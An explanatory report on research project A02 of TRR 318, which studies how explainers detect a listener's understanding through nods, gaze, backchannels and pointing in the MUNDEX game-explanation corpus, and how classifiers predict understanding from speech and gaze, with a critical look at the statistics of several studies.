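# How explainers detect understanding: project A02 of the research centre TRR 318 Constructing Explainability

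## The project and the recorded explanations it is built on

Project A02, "Monitoring the understanding of explanations", is a research project in linguistics and computational linguistics at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld in Germany. Its researchers study how an explainer can tell whether the listener is following, and how an artificial agent might learn to tell. The project belongs to TRR 318 "Constructing Explainability", a research centre at the two universities with funding from the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (DFG), Germany's main public funder of research. Angela Grimminger leads A02 in Paderborn, and Hendrik Buschmeier and Petra Wagner lead it in Bielefeld. The first phase ran from July 2021 to December 2025. According to Paderborn University's *TRR 318* page, the researchers planned to examine 80 conversations in which one person explains a game to another, and to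 build the findings into a system that detects and interprets signals such as nods. The second phase started in January 2026 and runs until June 2029. According to the university's *TRR 318-2* page, its goal is a computational architecture that lets an artificial explainer follow a person's understanding and adapt to it.

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who deal with them. Although A02 belongs to a centre for XAI, it spent its first phase largely on people explaining a board game to other people. It did so because of a premise that Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues set out in 2021, that both partners construct an explanation together while it is under way, so its right form depends on how the listener responds. Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2025) adopt this premise in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*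 and concentrate on everyday explanations, which vary more than scientific ones and depend more on what the listener wants the knowledge for. Lazarov (2025) adds a practical reason in *The reflection of interactional monitoring*, a doctoral thesis from the project. A02 wants to model an artificial agent that explains something to a human and adapts to signs of non-understanding, and for that it first needed detailed recordings of people doing the same.

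### Monitoring, scaffolding and the trouble with nods

Monitoring means watching the other person's behaviour during an explanation for signs of understanding or trouble, and interpreting those signs. The project takes the idea from Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych, who in 2004 published an experiment in which a director told a builder how to assemble a Lego model. According to the summary in *Gaze as Evidence for Common Grounding* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026), when directors could see the builder's workspace, builders displayed their understanding through actions, gaze and head gestures, and directors adjusted their utterances accordingly. The explainee also monitors the explainer, and each keeps the other informed about how the explanation is going.

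Scaffolding means adjusting an explanation to what the explainee currently understands. Lazarov traces the term to a 1976 paper by Wood and colleagues. An explainer who suspects that the explainee is having trouble can add a detail, complete a half-finished point or put a rule in other words, and otherwise can go on to the next topic. Scaffolding well depends on judging the explainee's understanding accurately, and the explainer has to keep doing this because understanding can fall as well as rise during a conversation.

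That reading is hard, and TRR 318's *Project A02* page uses the nod as its standard example. An explainee who nods may mean "I have understood", or may only mean "go on", hoping that the next sentence will clear things up. Short vocal responses such as "mhm", "yeah" and "okay" are also ambiguous. Linguists call them backchannels when the listener utters them without taking over the turn to speak, and Lazarov's review of the literature lists attention, perception, agreement and understanding among the things they can express. Even a nod together with a "yeah" therefore does not settle whether the explainee has understood.

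A plain "no" is clearer, but listeners seem to give little openly negative feedback. While the COVID-19 pandemic delayed the game recordings, Lazarov worked with ten recorded conversations in which hospital doctors explained a child's upcoming operation to the caregivers. Head shakes occurred only fourteen times around the topic changes examined in this study. If that is typical, an explainer mostly sees signals that look positive and has to work out from the context which of them really are positive.

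### What the project means by understanding

A02 works with four levels. Understanding, partial understanding and non-understanding form a scale. Misunderstanding falls outside it, because the explainee has taken in something false and believes it. Lazarov points out that a person in this state communicates complete understanding until one of the two partners detects a problem and starts to repair it. Somebody who has misunderstood a rule can therefore nod sincerely, and their state of mind would not make the nod look different from one of real understanding.

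Buschmeier and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of understanding that an explanation can produce. Comprehension, or "knowing that", is knowledge a person can put into words. Enabledness, or "knowing how", is the ability to do or decide something. Each can be shallow or deep. Their example is a short computer program that prints the counting song about 99 bottles on a wall by repeating a few lines as long as a counter stays above zero. Someone with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song and that the lines repeat. Someone with deep comprehension also sees how the shrinking counter eventually stops the repetition, and perhaps notices that the program will print the ungrammatical "1 bottles". Someone with shallow enabledness can make the song start at 77, but rearranging the program to fix the grammatical mistake takes deep enabledness. The two kinds depend on each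 other, and complex actions usually require some comprehension.

A board game calls for both, because a player has to know the rules and act on them. The team aimed for enabledness in the recordings, telling explainers that their partners should be able to play independently afterwards. However, the four levels that participants later used to judge understanding do not separate the two kinds. An explainee who reports "understanding" may mean that a rule made sense, or that she could have played by it.

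### How the team recorded MUNDEX

The recordings form a corpus named MUNDEX, short for "multimodal understanding of explanations", where "multimodal" refers to the mix of speech, gaze, gesture and other signals. Türk, Wagner and colleagues presented it in the paper *MUNDEX* at a symposium in Barcelona in April 2023. It contains 87 conversations in German, a few more than planned, between 32 explainers and 87 explainees. The explainers were 24 years old on average, as were the 62 explainees who gave their details. The corpus therefore mostly shows young adults and provides little evidence of how children or older people signal confusion.

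The game was *Deep Sea Adventure* (2014), which has both collaborative and competitive elements. Explainers could learn and practise it on their own a few days before the recording. Explainees did not know which game they would be taught. The partners had never met, and neither knew the goal of the study. Explainers were told only when to bring out the game and that the explainee should be able to play it by the end.

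That instruction divided each conversation into three phases:

- The explainer first explained with the game absent. The two sat together without board or pieces.
- The explainer then brought out the game and continued with it in view.
- Finally, the two played it together.

Because the first phase takes place without the game, explainers have to rely unusually heavily on speech and gesture. To show where a piece belongs, an explainer has to point at an empty spot, and the explainee has to imagine the piece there. All of Lazarov's own studies on MUNDEX use this phase, in 24 randomly selected conversations. The conversations lasted just under 27 minutes on average, and the first phase took about seven minutes, though this varied widely between pairs.

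Six cameras recorded each pair: two on the faces, two on the upper bodies, one from the side and one from above. Both people wore head-mounted microphones. *Hand Gestures, Nods and Co*, a TRR 318 news item about the corpus, reports more than 150 hours of audio and video. If the 24 conversations are representative, all 87 last only about 39 hours in total, so the 150 hours presumably include several views of the same conversation.

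Each explainer taught two or three explainees, one after another. The totals imply that 23 explainers had three partners and nine had two. According to the data set description in TRR 318's *MUNDEX Annotations* (2025), explainers taught several people because explainers differ in how they explain, which would muddle a comparison of explainees' feedback if every explainee had a different explainer. However, by the third conversation an explainer has already given the explanation twice, and three conversations with the same explainer are not independent evidence. This matters for every statistical test on the corpus, because there are far fewer explainers than conversations.

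### Video recall: asking people afterwards

To relate nods to understanding, the team needed an account of what each explainee had understood at particular moments. Cameras could not record this, so the team got it from the participants through a method called retrospective video recall.

Explainees did the task directly after their conversation, once they had played the game. Each sat alone at a computer and watched the recording from the side camera. They pressed a button to stop the video whenever a moment seemed relevant to a change in their understanding, and said aloud what had been going on. The explainers did the same, but interpreted the explainee's understanding rather than their own. They reviewed their two or three recordings in one session after finishing all their explanations, because doing so earlier might have changed how they explained to the next person.

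The team did not choose the moments or influence the comments. Participants were instructed to keep as far as possible to the four terms understanding, partial understanding, non-understanding and misunderstanding. Each explainee did one session and the explainer did a matching one, which produced 174 spoken reports in total.

To turn the reports into labels, the team recorded each participant's spoken comments and captured the screen at the same time, which showed the moment each comment referred to. The player software created an empty one-second segment at that point in the video. Annotators then loaded the segments into ELAN, a video annotation program, and typed in what the participant had said. The resulting timeline has judgements only at certain seconds.

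*Predicting States of Understanding in Explanatory Interactions Using Cognitive Load-Related Linguistic Cues* (Wang, Türk and colleagues, 2026) reports the explainees' own judgements in 21 conversations: 176 labels for understanding, 162 for partial understanding, 191 for non-understanding and 113 for misunderstanding. These counts do not measure how long each state lasted, because the explainees were commenting on changes, and a long stretch in which everything is clear may draw one comment or none. The number of labels per conversation is also uncertain, at about 31 in this study but about 17 in the study by Li and colleagues, who worked from the published annotations and found 432 valid explainee judgements in 26 conversations. The two studies used different selections of conversations, which may explain some of the gap, but they may also have used different labels.

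The established way to ask people during the explanation would be thinking aloud, in which participants voice their thoughts as they work on a task. *Why the gaze behavior of expert physicians and novice medical students differ*, an interview study from medical education, notes two drawbacks: talking can interfere with the task, and people think faster than they speak, so the report is incomplete. The first drawback makes the method nearly unusable in a conversation, because an explainee who said "now I'm lost" into a microphone would also be saying it to the explainer. Plain statements would then replace the ambiguous nods that A02 wants to study.

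*Retrospective video recall for analyzing cognitive processes in naturalistic explanations*, by Lazarov, Schaffer and colleagues in *Behavior Research Methods*, compares video recall with thinking aloud in more detail. It draws on three research projects that recorded board game explanations and then used video recall in different ways. A02 studied signals of understanding, another project studied how people's assumptions about their partner's knowledge change, and the third distinguished between understanding how a thing works and understanding what it is for. The paper treats video recall as a versatile method whose benefits and limits depend on the procedure.

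*Adding Why to What?* (2023), a study of how people explain the game *Quarto!*, used a different procedure from A02's. Researchers followed each explanation on a livestream and noted scenes that looked important, such as misunderstandings, repairs and questions that tested the explainee's knowledge. They then watched the recording with the explainer, stopped at those scenes and asked prepared questions. A02's participants instead chose what to comment on. This kept the researchers' expectations out of the comments, but how much was covered depended on each person's diligence and memory.

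### What a remembered judgement can show

Researchers doubted such reports before the project began. According to *Eliciting tacit knowledge*, researchers in education and medicine have used video to prompt people's memories since the 1960s. Early users assumed that people have some access to their own thoughts, can put them into words, and can recall them when they see the situation again. Later researchers disputed that assumption, and some now treat the comments as interpretations made while watching. *Cognitive processes of scientific problem-solving while using simulations* warns that people who report their mental processes afterwards may add, omit or alter some of them, so the study used thinking aloud instead.

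In A02, participants see themselves in the side camera's footage, which they could not do during the conversation. An explainee who watches herself frown and look away may conclude that she must have been confused, whether or not she remembers it. Her label would then come partly from the same visible behaviour that researchers later relate to it, and a link between frowns and confusion would reflect how people interpret frowns. This is less of a problem for the explainers' comments, because A02 also investigates how explainers interpret such signals. However, explainers comment after giving the same explanation once or twice more and seeing each partner play, so their comments may not match what they thought at the time.

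The labels are also imprecise in time. A participant has to notice something before pressing the button, so a one-second segment marks the time of the comment more accurately than the time of the event. Li and colleagues found that when explainer and explainee had apparently commented on the same episode, their labels were typically 4.4 seconds apart and often differed in level. To allow for the imprecise timing, Li and colleagues add two seconds on either side of the segment, and Wang and colleagues include the utterances just before and after the one at the label.

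Misunderstanding is the hardest case because the explainee doesn't notice it when it happens. Suppose that she misunderstands a rule in the fourth minute, nods, and discovers the mistake during play. Watching the video afterwards, she stops at the fourth minute and says "misunderstanding". The comment may well be correct, but it is a judgement based on what she learned later rather than a memory of her mental state, since she believed at the time that she understood. The delay is a strength of the method here, because she could not have reported the misunderstanding during the explanation. However, video recall can identify only the misunderstandings that somebody discovered. If the mistake never came up in play, the same moment is labelled as understanding or not labelled at all. The 113 misunderstandings that Wang and colleagues count are therefore probably an undercount, and some of the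 176 moments of understanding may be misunderstandings that nobody noticed.

### Annotation and release

Besides the recall comments, the team annotated the conversations, partly by hand and partly with software. The annotations cover the words, acoustic features such as pitch and voice quality, the discourse function of utterances, gaze, head and hand gestures, and adaptors (movements such as touching one's own face). Coders marked whether each person was looking at the partner, at the table or away, and a separate layer marks when the two looked at each other. *Annotation Schemes Project A02 "Monitoring the understanding of explanations"* (Lazarov, Türk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the coding rules.

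Researchers test whether such rules work by comparing how different coders label the same material. Wang and colleagues describe agreement on the labels drawn from the recall comments as high, measuring it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance. High agreement means that the coders interpreted the participants' comments similarly. It does not show whether the participants were right about what they had understood.

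On 24 September 2025 the team published the annotations as version 0.7 of an open data set, without video or audio, to protect the participants' privacy. Li and colleagues at Utrecht University, who were among the outside researchers to use it, found 45 annotation files, about half the number of conversations. Only 26 of these files include gaze for both people, and those 26 conversations involve nine explainers. The gaze coding in them is also incomplete. The Utrecht group had to drop 149 of 956 labelled moments because too little of the surrounding gaze was coded, and 139 of these came from conversations with just two of the explainers.

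Outsiders can thus count, compare and model the annotations, but without the videos they cannot check a doubtful nod or measure anything the annotators left out. For example, they cannot repeat the step in which Wang and colleagues used software to estimate the explainees' gaze from the videos.

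## How human explainers respond to the listener's gaze, nods and words

If explainers monitor their partners, their explanations should change with what the partner does. Lazarov looks for such changes in whether explainers stay with a topic or move on, and in how many pointing gestures they make. His thesis includes two studies of each. The researchers did not intervene in any of the conversations, so the evidence is limited to what explainees and explainers did around the same time.

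### When physicians move on

The first study uses the hospital recordings mentioned earlier. The team filmed eleven conversations in the paediatric department of a German hospital and discarded one because the camera angle hid the caregiver's behaviour. In the other ten, seven physicians explained a child's operation to twelve caregivers, taking 11 minutes on average. The operation required the caregivers' consent, and the stakes were much higher than in a board game. To avoid disturbing the caregivers, the team used two cameras and no headsets or eye trackers.

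Coders divided each explanation into new topics and elaborations of earlier ones. In one conversation, a physician introduced a new topic by saying that the child would later be able to eat without restrictions. The physician then elaborated twice, saying that even fast food and gummy bears would be fine and that the child's digestive tract was normal. The next new topic was ultrasound check-ups. Across the ten conversations, the physicians moved into an elaboration 289 times and from an elaboration to a new topic 213 times.

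For each change, the team looked at what the caregiver had begun to do in the second before it. The caregiver's gaze could stay steady, move away from the physician (to the documents or elsewhere), or shift in some other way. Each of these could occur alone, with a nod, with a backchannel, or with both, which makes twelve combinations. The team chose the one-second window as a first attempt because no earlier research had established how quickly explainers react to such signals.

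Physicians were especially likely to move to a new topic when caregivers looked away, nodded and gave a backchannel together. The mean proportion was .63 for new topics and .15 for elaborations, a statistically significant difference. Lazarov calculated these proportions within each conversation and then averaged them. The two proportions should add up to 1 in any conversation where the combination occurred, but the averages add up to only .78, so conversations without it seem to have been counted as zeros. If those conversations are left out, physicians moved on about four times in five after this combination, compared with 42 per cent of all 502 changes.

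The zeros matter more for the rarer combinations. For example, Lazarov reports that a nod and a backchannel with some other shift of gaze predict an elaboration, but the mean proportion of elaborations after that combination was .05, compared with .63 for steady gaze alone, and the pooled counts lean towards new topics. The positive estimate may be missing a minus sign. Steady gaze came before elaborations more often than before new topics, but the statistical model showed no significant difference, and almost any signal would show the same pattern because 58 per cent of the changes are elaborations.

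Lazarov suggests that signals which are ambiguous on their own become less ambiguous together, and that physicians may have taken the combination as a sign of understanding. This is plausible, but the study did not measure understanding. A caregiver who says "okay", nods and looks down at the form may have understood, or may have heard enough. The physician's plan to move on could also have prompted these signals, because listeners can often hear that a speaker is finishing a point and may respond this way. The team did not code where the physicians were looking either, so it is unclear whether the physicians saw the nods.

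### Looking away before a change of topic

The second study adds the explainer's gaze. Its hypotheses draw on Federico Rossano's 2012 analysis of everyday conversations between two or three people, which found that topics tended to continue when the speakers looked at each other and to close when they looked away. One chapter of Lazarov's thesis gives the figures as 84 per cent for mutual gaze and continuation and 95 per cent for gaze withdrawal and closure, but the manuscript in the appendix reverses them. The pattern is strong in both versions. Rossano's speakers were sometimes eating or playing cards as they talked, whereas the explainers and explainees in MUNDEX had nothing else to do.

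Lazarov and Angela Grimminger checked the gaze of both people before each change of topic in the 24 MUNDEX explanations, during the phase without the game. A topic was a part of the rules, such as the submarine or the oxygen supply. They counted a gaze withdrawal if at least one person had looked away and not looked back before the change. On average, gaze withdrawal preceded 80 per cent of the changes and mutual gaze 20 per cent.

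The 80 per cent is not directly comparable with Rossano's figures, which describe how often a topic closes once people have looked away. It is the share of topic changes before which people had already looked away, and it means little without knowing how often they look away at other times. They do so a lot. In *A dual mobile eye tracking study on natural eye contact during live interactions*, people talking in pairs spent far more time without mutual gaze than with it. In MUNDEX, explainers also pointed at imaginary pieces on a table, which gave both people a reason to look down. If a pair spends 80 per cent of the whole phase not looking at each other, the same figure will turn up before topic changes even if gaze has nothing to do with them.

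The published version, *How are gaze aversions and mutual gaze related to the topical development* (Lazarov and Grimminger, 2026), addresses this problem by comparing topic changes with moments when the topic continued. Lazarov and Grimminger found a relation between looking away and topic changes, whichever person made the change, so the result no longer depends on the 80 per cent alone. They did not find the expected relation between mutual gaze and continuation. This is a little surprising because two people are either looking at each other or not, so each hypothesis nearly implies the other. They suggest that speakers also look at their listeners at the end of an utterance to get feedback, which would put some mutual gaze just before topic changes.

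The earlier version also shows who looked away before a topic change. Before changes by the explainer, the explainer alone had looked away 9.8 times per conversation on average and the explainee alone 2.6 times. Before changes by the explainee, the explainee alone had looked away 2.3 times on average and the explainer alone 0.5 times. In some cases, both had looked away. Explainees made few topic changes, and as far as the team could see, these were mostly questions about something unclear.

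The person who changes the topic is usually the one who looks away. This may have more to do with starting to speak than with changing the topic. According to older research summarised in *Speaking and Listening with the Eyes*, speakers tend to look away as they begin to talk and look back when they are about to finish. Somebody who introduces a new rule is also starting to speak, and is probably planning the sentence. Lazarov and Grimminger based their hypothesis on this habit, so their finding confirms the habit in a new setting but doesn't distinguish a change of topic from the start of any other utterance.

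This finding is also hard to reconcile with the idea that explainers change topic because of something they have just seen. An explainer who is looking at the table when she changes topic cannot be watching the explainee's face closely at that moment. She may have checked it a few seconds earlier, or she may be relying on a "mhm" she heard without looking. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to track her gaze for longer and include nods and backchannels, which this study left out.

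### Pointing after a judgement of understanding

The gesture studies are based on the idea that pointing helps people understand, particularly when what is being discussed is absent. If so, explainers would be expected to point less once the explainee has understood and more when the explainee is having trouble. Lazarov cites two earlier studies that gave some reason to expect this. In one, speakers made fewer pointing and depicting gestures after listeners signalled that they understood. In the other, teachers made more of these gestures when students showed that they had not understood.

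In *Variations in explainers' gesture deixis in explanations related to the monitoring of explainees' understanding*, Lazarov and Grimminger (2024) tested the idea on the same 24 explanations, given by eight explainers. They took the explainers' judgements from video recall and counted the pointing gestures between consecutive comments. The count included pointing gestures that also did something else, such as tracing the shape of a game piece at its imagined place or beating time on an important word.

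The explainers pointed about as much after understanding as after non-understanding, and the small difference was not significant. They pointed significantly less after partial understanding and misunderstanding, the opposite of the prediction. In the statistical model, the count was about 28 per cent lower after partial understanding than after understanding, and about half as high after misunderstanding. Lazarov and Grimminger's explanation is that explainers had to keep pointing, whatever they thought of the explainee's understanding, because the board was missing and both people had to share an imagined layout.

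However, the study used counts rather than rates. A two-minute interval will contain more gestures than a twenty-second one, even if the explainer gestures at a constant pace. The model formula includes the level of understanding and the identities of the explainer and explainee, but no term for interval length.

The counts also seem to be totals for a whole conversation rather than for single intervals. The explainers made 226 usable comments in 24 phases of about seven minutes, or roughly one every 45 seconds, so an average of 46 gestures per interval would mean pointing about once a second. The published fit statistics suggest the same. AIC and BIC differ by *k*(ln *n* − 2), where *k* is the number of estimated parameters and *n* the number of data points. With a difference of 12.7 and six parameters, *n* is about 61, far fewer than the 226 comments.

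If the counts are totals, they depend heavily on how many comments of each kind an explainer made. The table shows the average number of gestures divided by the average number of comments, in conversations where that kind of comment occurred.

| Explainer's judgement | Comments in all | Comments per conversation | Pointing gestures, mean | Gestures per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 89 | 4.9 | 46.2 | about 9 |
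| Partial understanding | 58 | 3.4 | 38.0 | about 11 |
| Non-understanding | 61 | 2.5 | 61.4 | about 24 |
| Misunderstanding | 18 | 2.0 | 27.3 | about 14 |

Pointing per comment is lowest after understanding and highest after non-understanding, as originally predicted. This rough calculation is not enough to support the hypothesis, because clearing up a problem takes time and the intervals after non-understanding may have been longer. But it means the published result is poor evidence that pointing stays stable. Gestures per minute would be a much better measure, and the team could calculate them from the existing annotations.

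### Pointing after what the explainee says

The other gesture study replaces the explainers' later judgements with what explainees said at the time. It covers 15 explanations by five explainers, again without the game on the table. Coders sorted the explainees' utterances into three levels:

- Understanding included backchannels such as "okay" and "yes", repetitions of what the explainer had said, and correct completions of the explainer's sentences.
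- Partial understanding included yes-or-no questions and requests for confirmation.
- Non-understanding included open questions and plain statements such as "I don't get it".

Hesitant sounds and delayed answers could fall under either of the last two levels. Lazarov again predicted that pointing would fall after signals of understanding and rise after the others. On average, 78% of each explainer's pointing gestures followed signals of understanding, 18% followed signals of partial understanding and 4% followed signals of non-understanding. All the differences were significant, but in the opposite direction to the prediction. Lazarov concludes that pointing increases after signals of understanding.

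The shares do not support that conclusion, because they also depend on how often each signal occurs. Suppose an explainee gives 20 signals, of which 16 show understanding, three partial understanding and one non-understanding. One explainer ignores the signals and makes five pointing gestures after each. Another behaves as Lazarov predicted and points twice as much after non-understanding as after understanding.

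| Signal | Number of signals | Steady explainer: gestures after each | Share | Adapting explainer: gestures after each | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 16 | 5 | .80 | 4 | .71 |
| Partial understanding | 3 | 5 | .15 | 6 | .20 |
| Non-understanding | 1 | 5 | .05 | 8 | .09 |

The steady explainer's shares are almost the same as the real ones, although she does not react to the explainee. The adapting explainer's shares also peak after understanding. Shares like .78, .18 and .04 could therefore result from more pointing after understanding, less pointing, or no change. The real explainees probably gave many more signals of understanding than of trouble, since every "yes" and "okay" counted as a signal of understanding. Dividing the number of gestures by the number of signals, or better, by the time after them, would remove the problem.

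A further weakness of this study's coding is that it counts "yeah" as understanding, although the project began from the observation that the word may only mean "go on". Even a corrected analysis would show how explainers respond to positive-sounding words, which is worth knowing but differs from how they respond to understanding.

### Differences between explainers and between their partners

Because each explainer in these samples taught three people, the team could test whether explainers behave much the same with everyone or adjust to each partner. Lazarov concludes that they largely follow a topic structure they have prepared, but fit their gestures to the person in front of them. In the gaze study, the variance was 0.23 between explainers and only 0.06 between partners of the same explainer. For pointing after the explainers' own judgements, it was 0.08 between explainers and 0.21 between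 partners.

Both analyses use counts that grow with the length of the explanation, which weakens the evidence for this idea, though it would make sense for people who had learned the rules a few days earlier. The length of the phase without the game had a standard deviation of almost four minutes. An explainer who takes ten minutes with one partner and five with another will probably point more often in the longer conversation, even at the same pace. The explainer may talk longer because that partner needs more help, but that would be an adjustment in time rather than in gesturing.

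Lazarov also cites the study of pointing after verbal signals, where he reports about 7.6 times as much variance between partners as between explainers. Both variances are below one billionth, and they have to be close to zero because the three shares add up to 1 in every conversation and so have the same average everywhere. The ratio therefore gives no information about individual explainers. The same applies to another study in the thesis, on which gestures accompany which topics. The medical recordings also give little information about partners, since only three of the seven physicians appear in more than one of the ten conversations.

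### Is monitoring the cause?

Lazarov concludes that explainers adapt to the feedback they monitor. This requires an explainer to notice a signal, interpret it and explain differently as a result. The studies record the signal and the explanation around it, but not whether the explainer noticed or interpreted the signal. One would expect the medical result if physicians were monitoring caregivers, but also if both people simply recognised that a topic was finished.

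The MUNDEX annotations would allow a better test of whether nods influence explainers, because they record where the explainer was looking. If they do, a nod should make more difference when the explainer is looking at the explainee than when she is looking at the table. If it makes the same difference either way, she is probably reacting to something else, or the explainee is reacting to her. An experiment could go further by hiding the explainee from the explainer in some conversations, much as Clark and Krych hid the builder's workspace.

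Lazarov proposes linking the topic changes to the comments from video recall. This would show whether explainers tend to move on at moments that they or their partners later describe as understanding. The result would still be a correlation, but it would take into account the explainee's understanding, which neither topic study measured.

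## Predicting understanding from words and gaze

Lazarov's studies look at how explainers respond to signals. Other work in A02 tries to predict an explainee's level of understanding by computer, using the labels from video recall as the correct answers.

Türk, Lazarov and colleagues (2024) made the first attempt in *Predictability of understanding in explanatory interactions based on multimodal cues*. They expected a mixture of vocal sounds, facial expressions and movements of the torso, head and hands to show whether explainees were following. To test this, they used data from 21 explainers and explainees to train a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. The classifier could distinguish stretches of conversation with understanding from those without it, and the useful cues came from the voice and many parts of the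 body.

However, Türk and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over to other people, because the data were sparse and individuals varied widely. This is a serious limit for an artificial explainer, which will mostly deal with strangers. If one person frowns when confused and another when concentrating, a classifier trained on the first will misjudge the second.

### Measuring mental effort

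Wang and colleagues extended this work to all four levels of understanding, using 642 labelled moments from 21 conversations. They looked for signs of cognitive load, the amount of working memory that a task takes up, rather than collecting as many visible signals as possible. They expected load to be related to understanding, and estimated it from the explainer's speech and the explainee's gaze.

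Their first measure is how predictable the words are. The surprisal of a word *w*ᵢ is the negative logarithm of its probability, given the words before it:

surprisal(*w*ᵢ) = −log *P*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁)

With logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1024 has 10 bits. Reading studies have found that people take longer over words with high surprisal. The information value of an utterance of *n* words is the average:

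information value = (1/*n*) Σ surprisal(*w*ᵢ)

Wang and colleagues took the probabilities from a German version of GPT-2, an early language model.

They measured sentence structure with a syntactic complexity score and average dependency length. The score increases with the number of words, the number of heads (words that other words depend on) and the depth of the sentence's grammatical tree. Average dependency length is the average number of words between a word and its head. For example, in "the diver who picks up the most treasure wins", six words separate "diver" from its head, "wins".

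The gaze measure comes from *Does Listener Gaze in Face-to-Face Interaction Follow the Entropy Rate Constancy Principle*, in which Wang and Buschmeier (2023) analysed 58 MUNDEX explanations. The program OpenFace estimated the explainee's gaze from the video, and a clustering algorithm found the region where most of it fell. A grid of three by three fields around this region gave each gaze direction a label *d* from 1 to 9, with 5 in the middle. A second label *v*, also from 1 to 9, described the depth component of the two eyes' gaze, which changes with posture and head position. The two combine into one of 81 labels:

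*g* = 9(*d* − 1) + *v*

An explainee with the usual direction and depth gets 9 × 4 + 5 = 41. A neural network then learned to predict each label from the ones before it, much as GPT-2 predicts words. Gaze entropy is the average surprisal of the labels in a sequence of length *T*:

gaze entropy = −(1/*T*) Σ log *P*(*g*ₜ | *g*₁, …, *g*ₜ₋₁)

It is low when the explainee's gaze follows a pattern that the network has learned, and high when the next label is hard to predict. Wang and Buschmeier acknowledge that the measurements are noisy because the cameras filmed over the other person's shoulder from slightly above and were not set up for eye tracking.

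The early gaze studies tested a principle from research on written text and did not examine understanding. The principle implies that gaze should become harder to predict from its recent past as a conversation goes on. The 2023 results were inconclusive. In 2024, Wang, Xu and colleagues reported a small but significant rise in unpredictability in *How Much Does Nonverbal Communication Conform to Entropy Rate Constancy?*. Perplexity, the exponential of the entropy, increased by about 0.006 per seven-second step in the shortest conversations, 0.001 in the middle group and less than a millionth in the seven longest. Such a drift could distort comparisons between levels of understanding. If explainees report understanding more often towards the end, reported understanding will tend to coincide with higher gaze entropy even if the two are unrelated.

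### Small differences between the four levels

Wang and colleagues calculated each measure over the labelled utterance and the utterances immediately before and after it. Information value, syntactic complexity and gaze entropy differed significantly between the levels of understanding, but the effects were very small. Dependency length did not differ significantly.

Each measure differed significantly between only one pair of levels. Information value differed between partial understanding and misunderstanding, gaze entropy between non-understanding and misunderstanding, and the complexity score between understanding and partial understanding. None differed significantly between understanding and non-understanding, which is probably the distinction an explainer needs most. The tests treat the 642 labels as independent, although they come from only 21 conversations.

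Information value tended to be higher around moments of understanding and partial understanding than around the other two levels, although one might expect explainees to report more trouble when the speech was harder to process. Wang and colleagues suggest that listeners may pay more attention when speech contains more information, but say that this needs further experiments.

Repetition could also produce this pattern. An explainer who notices trouble may repeat a rule or put it in similar words, and repeated words are easy for a language model to predict. The three utterances include the one after the label, so they may contain this kind of repair. Low information value would then be a result of the trouble rather than a cause. Syntactic complexity was higher for both understanding and non-understanding, so it does not support a simple rule in either direction.

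### Adding the cues to a language model

Weak cues can still be useful in combination, so Wang and colleagues gave classifiers the three significant cues along with the text. Their main classifier used German BERT, a language model that turns text into lists of numbers through a series of layers. They fine-tuned it on the labelled utterances, joined the three cue values to the output of its last four layers, and fed the result to a final layer that chose one of the four levels. For comparison, they trained random forest and XGBoost, two methods that combine decision trees, on weighted word counts with and without the cues.

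The table shows the average macro-F1 in ten-fold cross-validation, with the standard deviation across folds in brackets. In this procedure, the researchers divide the labels into ten parts and test on each after training on the other nine.

| Classifier | Text alone | Text and three cues |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | .756 (.058) | .793 (.031) |
| XGBoost | .693 (.052) | .708 (.050) |
| German BERT | .758 (.158) | .812 (.042) |

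All of these scores are far above chance. A classifier that always chose non-understanding, the most common level, would have a macro-F1 of about .11. The cues improved all three classifiers, and German BERT improved the most, by .054.

That gain is less certain than it looks, because the text-only scores varied widely between folds. If nine folds had scored about .81 and one about .28, the mean and standard deviation would match the published .758 and .158. The published accuracies fit the same pattern. In that case, the text-only model would have matched the combined one except for one failed training run, which can happen when a large network is fine-tuned on a few hundred examples. Other sets of scores would also fit, and a separate test on 30 per cent of the data showed a similar gain, from about .75 to .80, so the cues probably do help somewhat. The random forest may be better evidence,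 since it gained .037 and its scores varied less.

Misunderstanding was the hardest level for German BERT, with an F1 of .70 from text alone and .78 with the cues. When the combined model missed a misunderstanding, it predicted the other three levels about equally often. Wang and colleagues suggest that this level was harder because it had fewer examples and because people may not notice a misunderstanding until later.

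### Testing on unfamiliar people

The study does not establish that the classifier achieved its macro-F1 of .812 on conversations it had never seen. Wang and colleagues describe their folds as stratified, meaning each has the same mix of the four levels, but they do not describe grouping the labels by conversation. Each conversation has about 31 labels, so without grouping, almost every test label would come from a conversation that had also supplied training labels.

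The neighbouring utterances make this problem worse. If an explainee commented on two successive utterances, the texts for the two labels share two of their three utterances. When one label is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the classifier can match the wording and repeat the label it learned, which will often be correct if understanding changes slowly. It could also learn an explainer's favourite phrases, or how a particular pair talked about a rule that the explainee found hard. How much this raised the score is unknown.

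Li and colleagues used a stricter test in their reanalysis of 26 MUNDEX conversations. They divided the data into five parts, keeping each explainer's conversations together, so that they always tested the classifier on explainers who were not in the training data. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and used only gaze. Its inputs were how long each person looked at the partner, at the table or away, and how long the two looked at each other. It was trained to distinguish understanding from the other three levels combined, using 807 stretches of about five seconds around the labels.

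The macro-F1 was .564, compared with .544 for a model given only whether the judgement came from the explainer or the explainee. This simpler model works because explainers judged the explainee to have understood more often than explainees did themselves. The published scores imply about 49 per cent of judgements against 39 per cent. When Li and colleagues divided the explainers into groups in 30 other ways, gaze improved on the simpler model by .017 on average and by .027 at most. The gain was positive in all but one case, so gaze seems to contain some information about understanding, but very little.

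The scores of .812 and .564 are not directly comparable, so they do not show that words are much better than gaze. Wang and colleagues used both text and gaze, while Li and colleagues used no text. One study had four classes and the other had two, so even random guessing would give different scores. Wang and colleagues predicted only explainees' own reports, whereas Li and colleagues mixed these with explainers' judgements. Only Li and colleagues are known to have tested on unfamiliar explainers.

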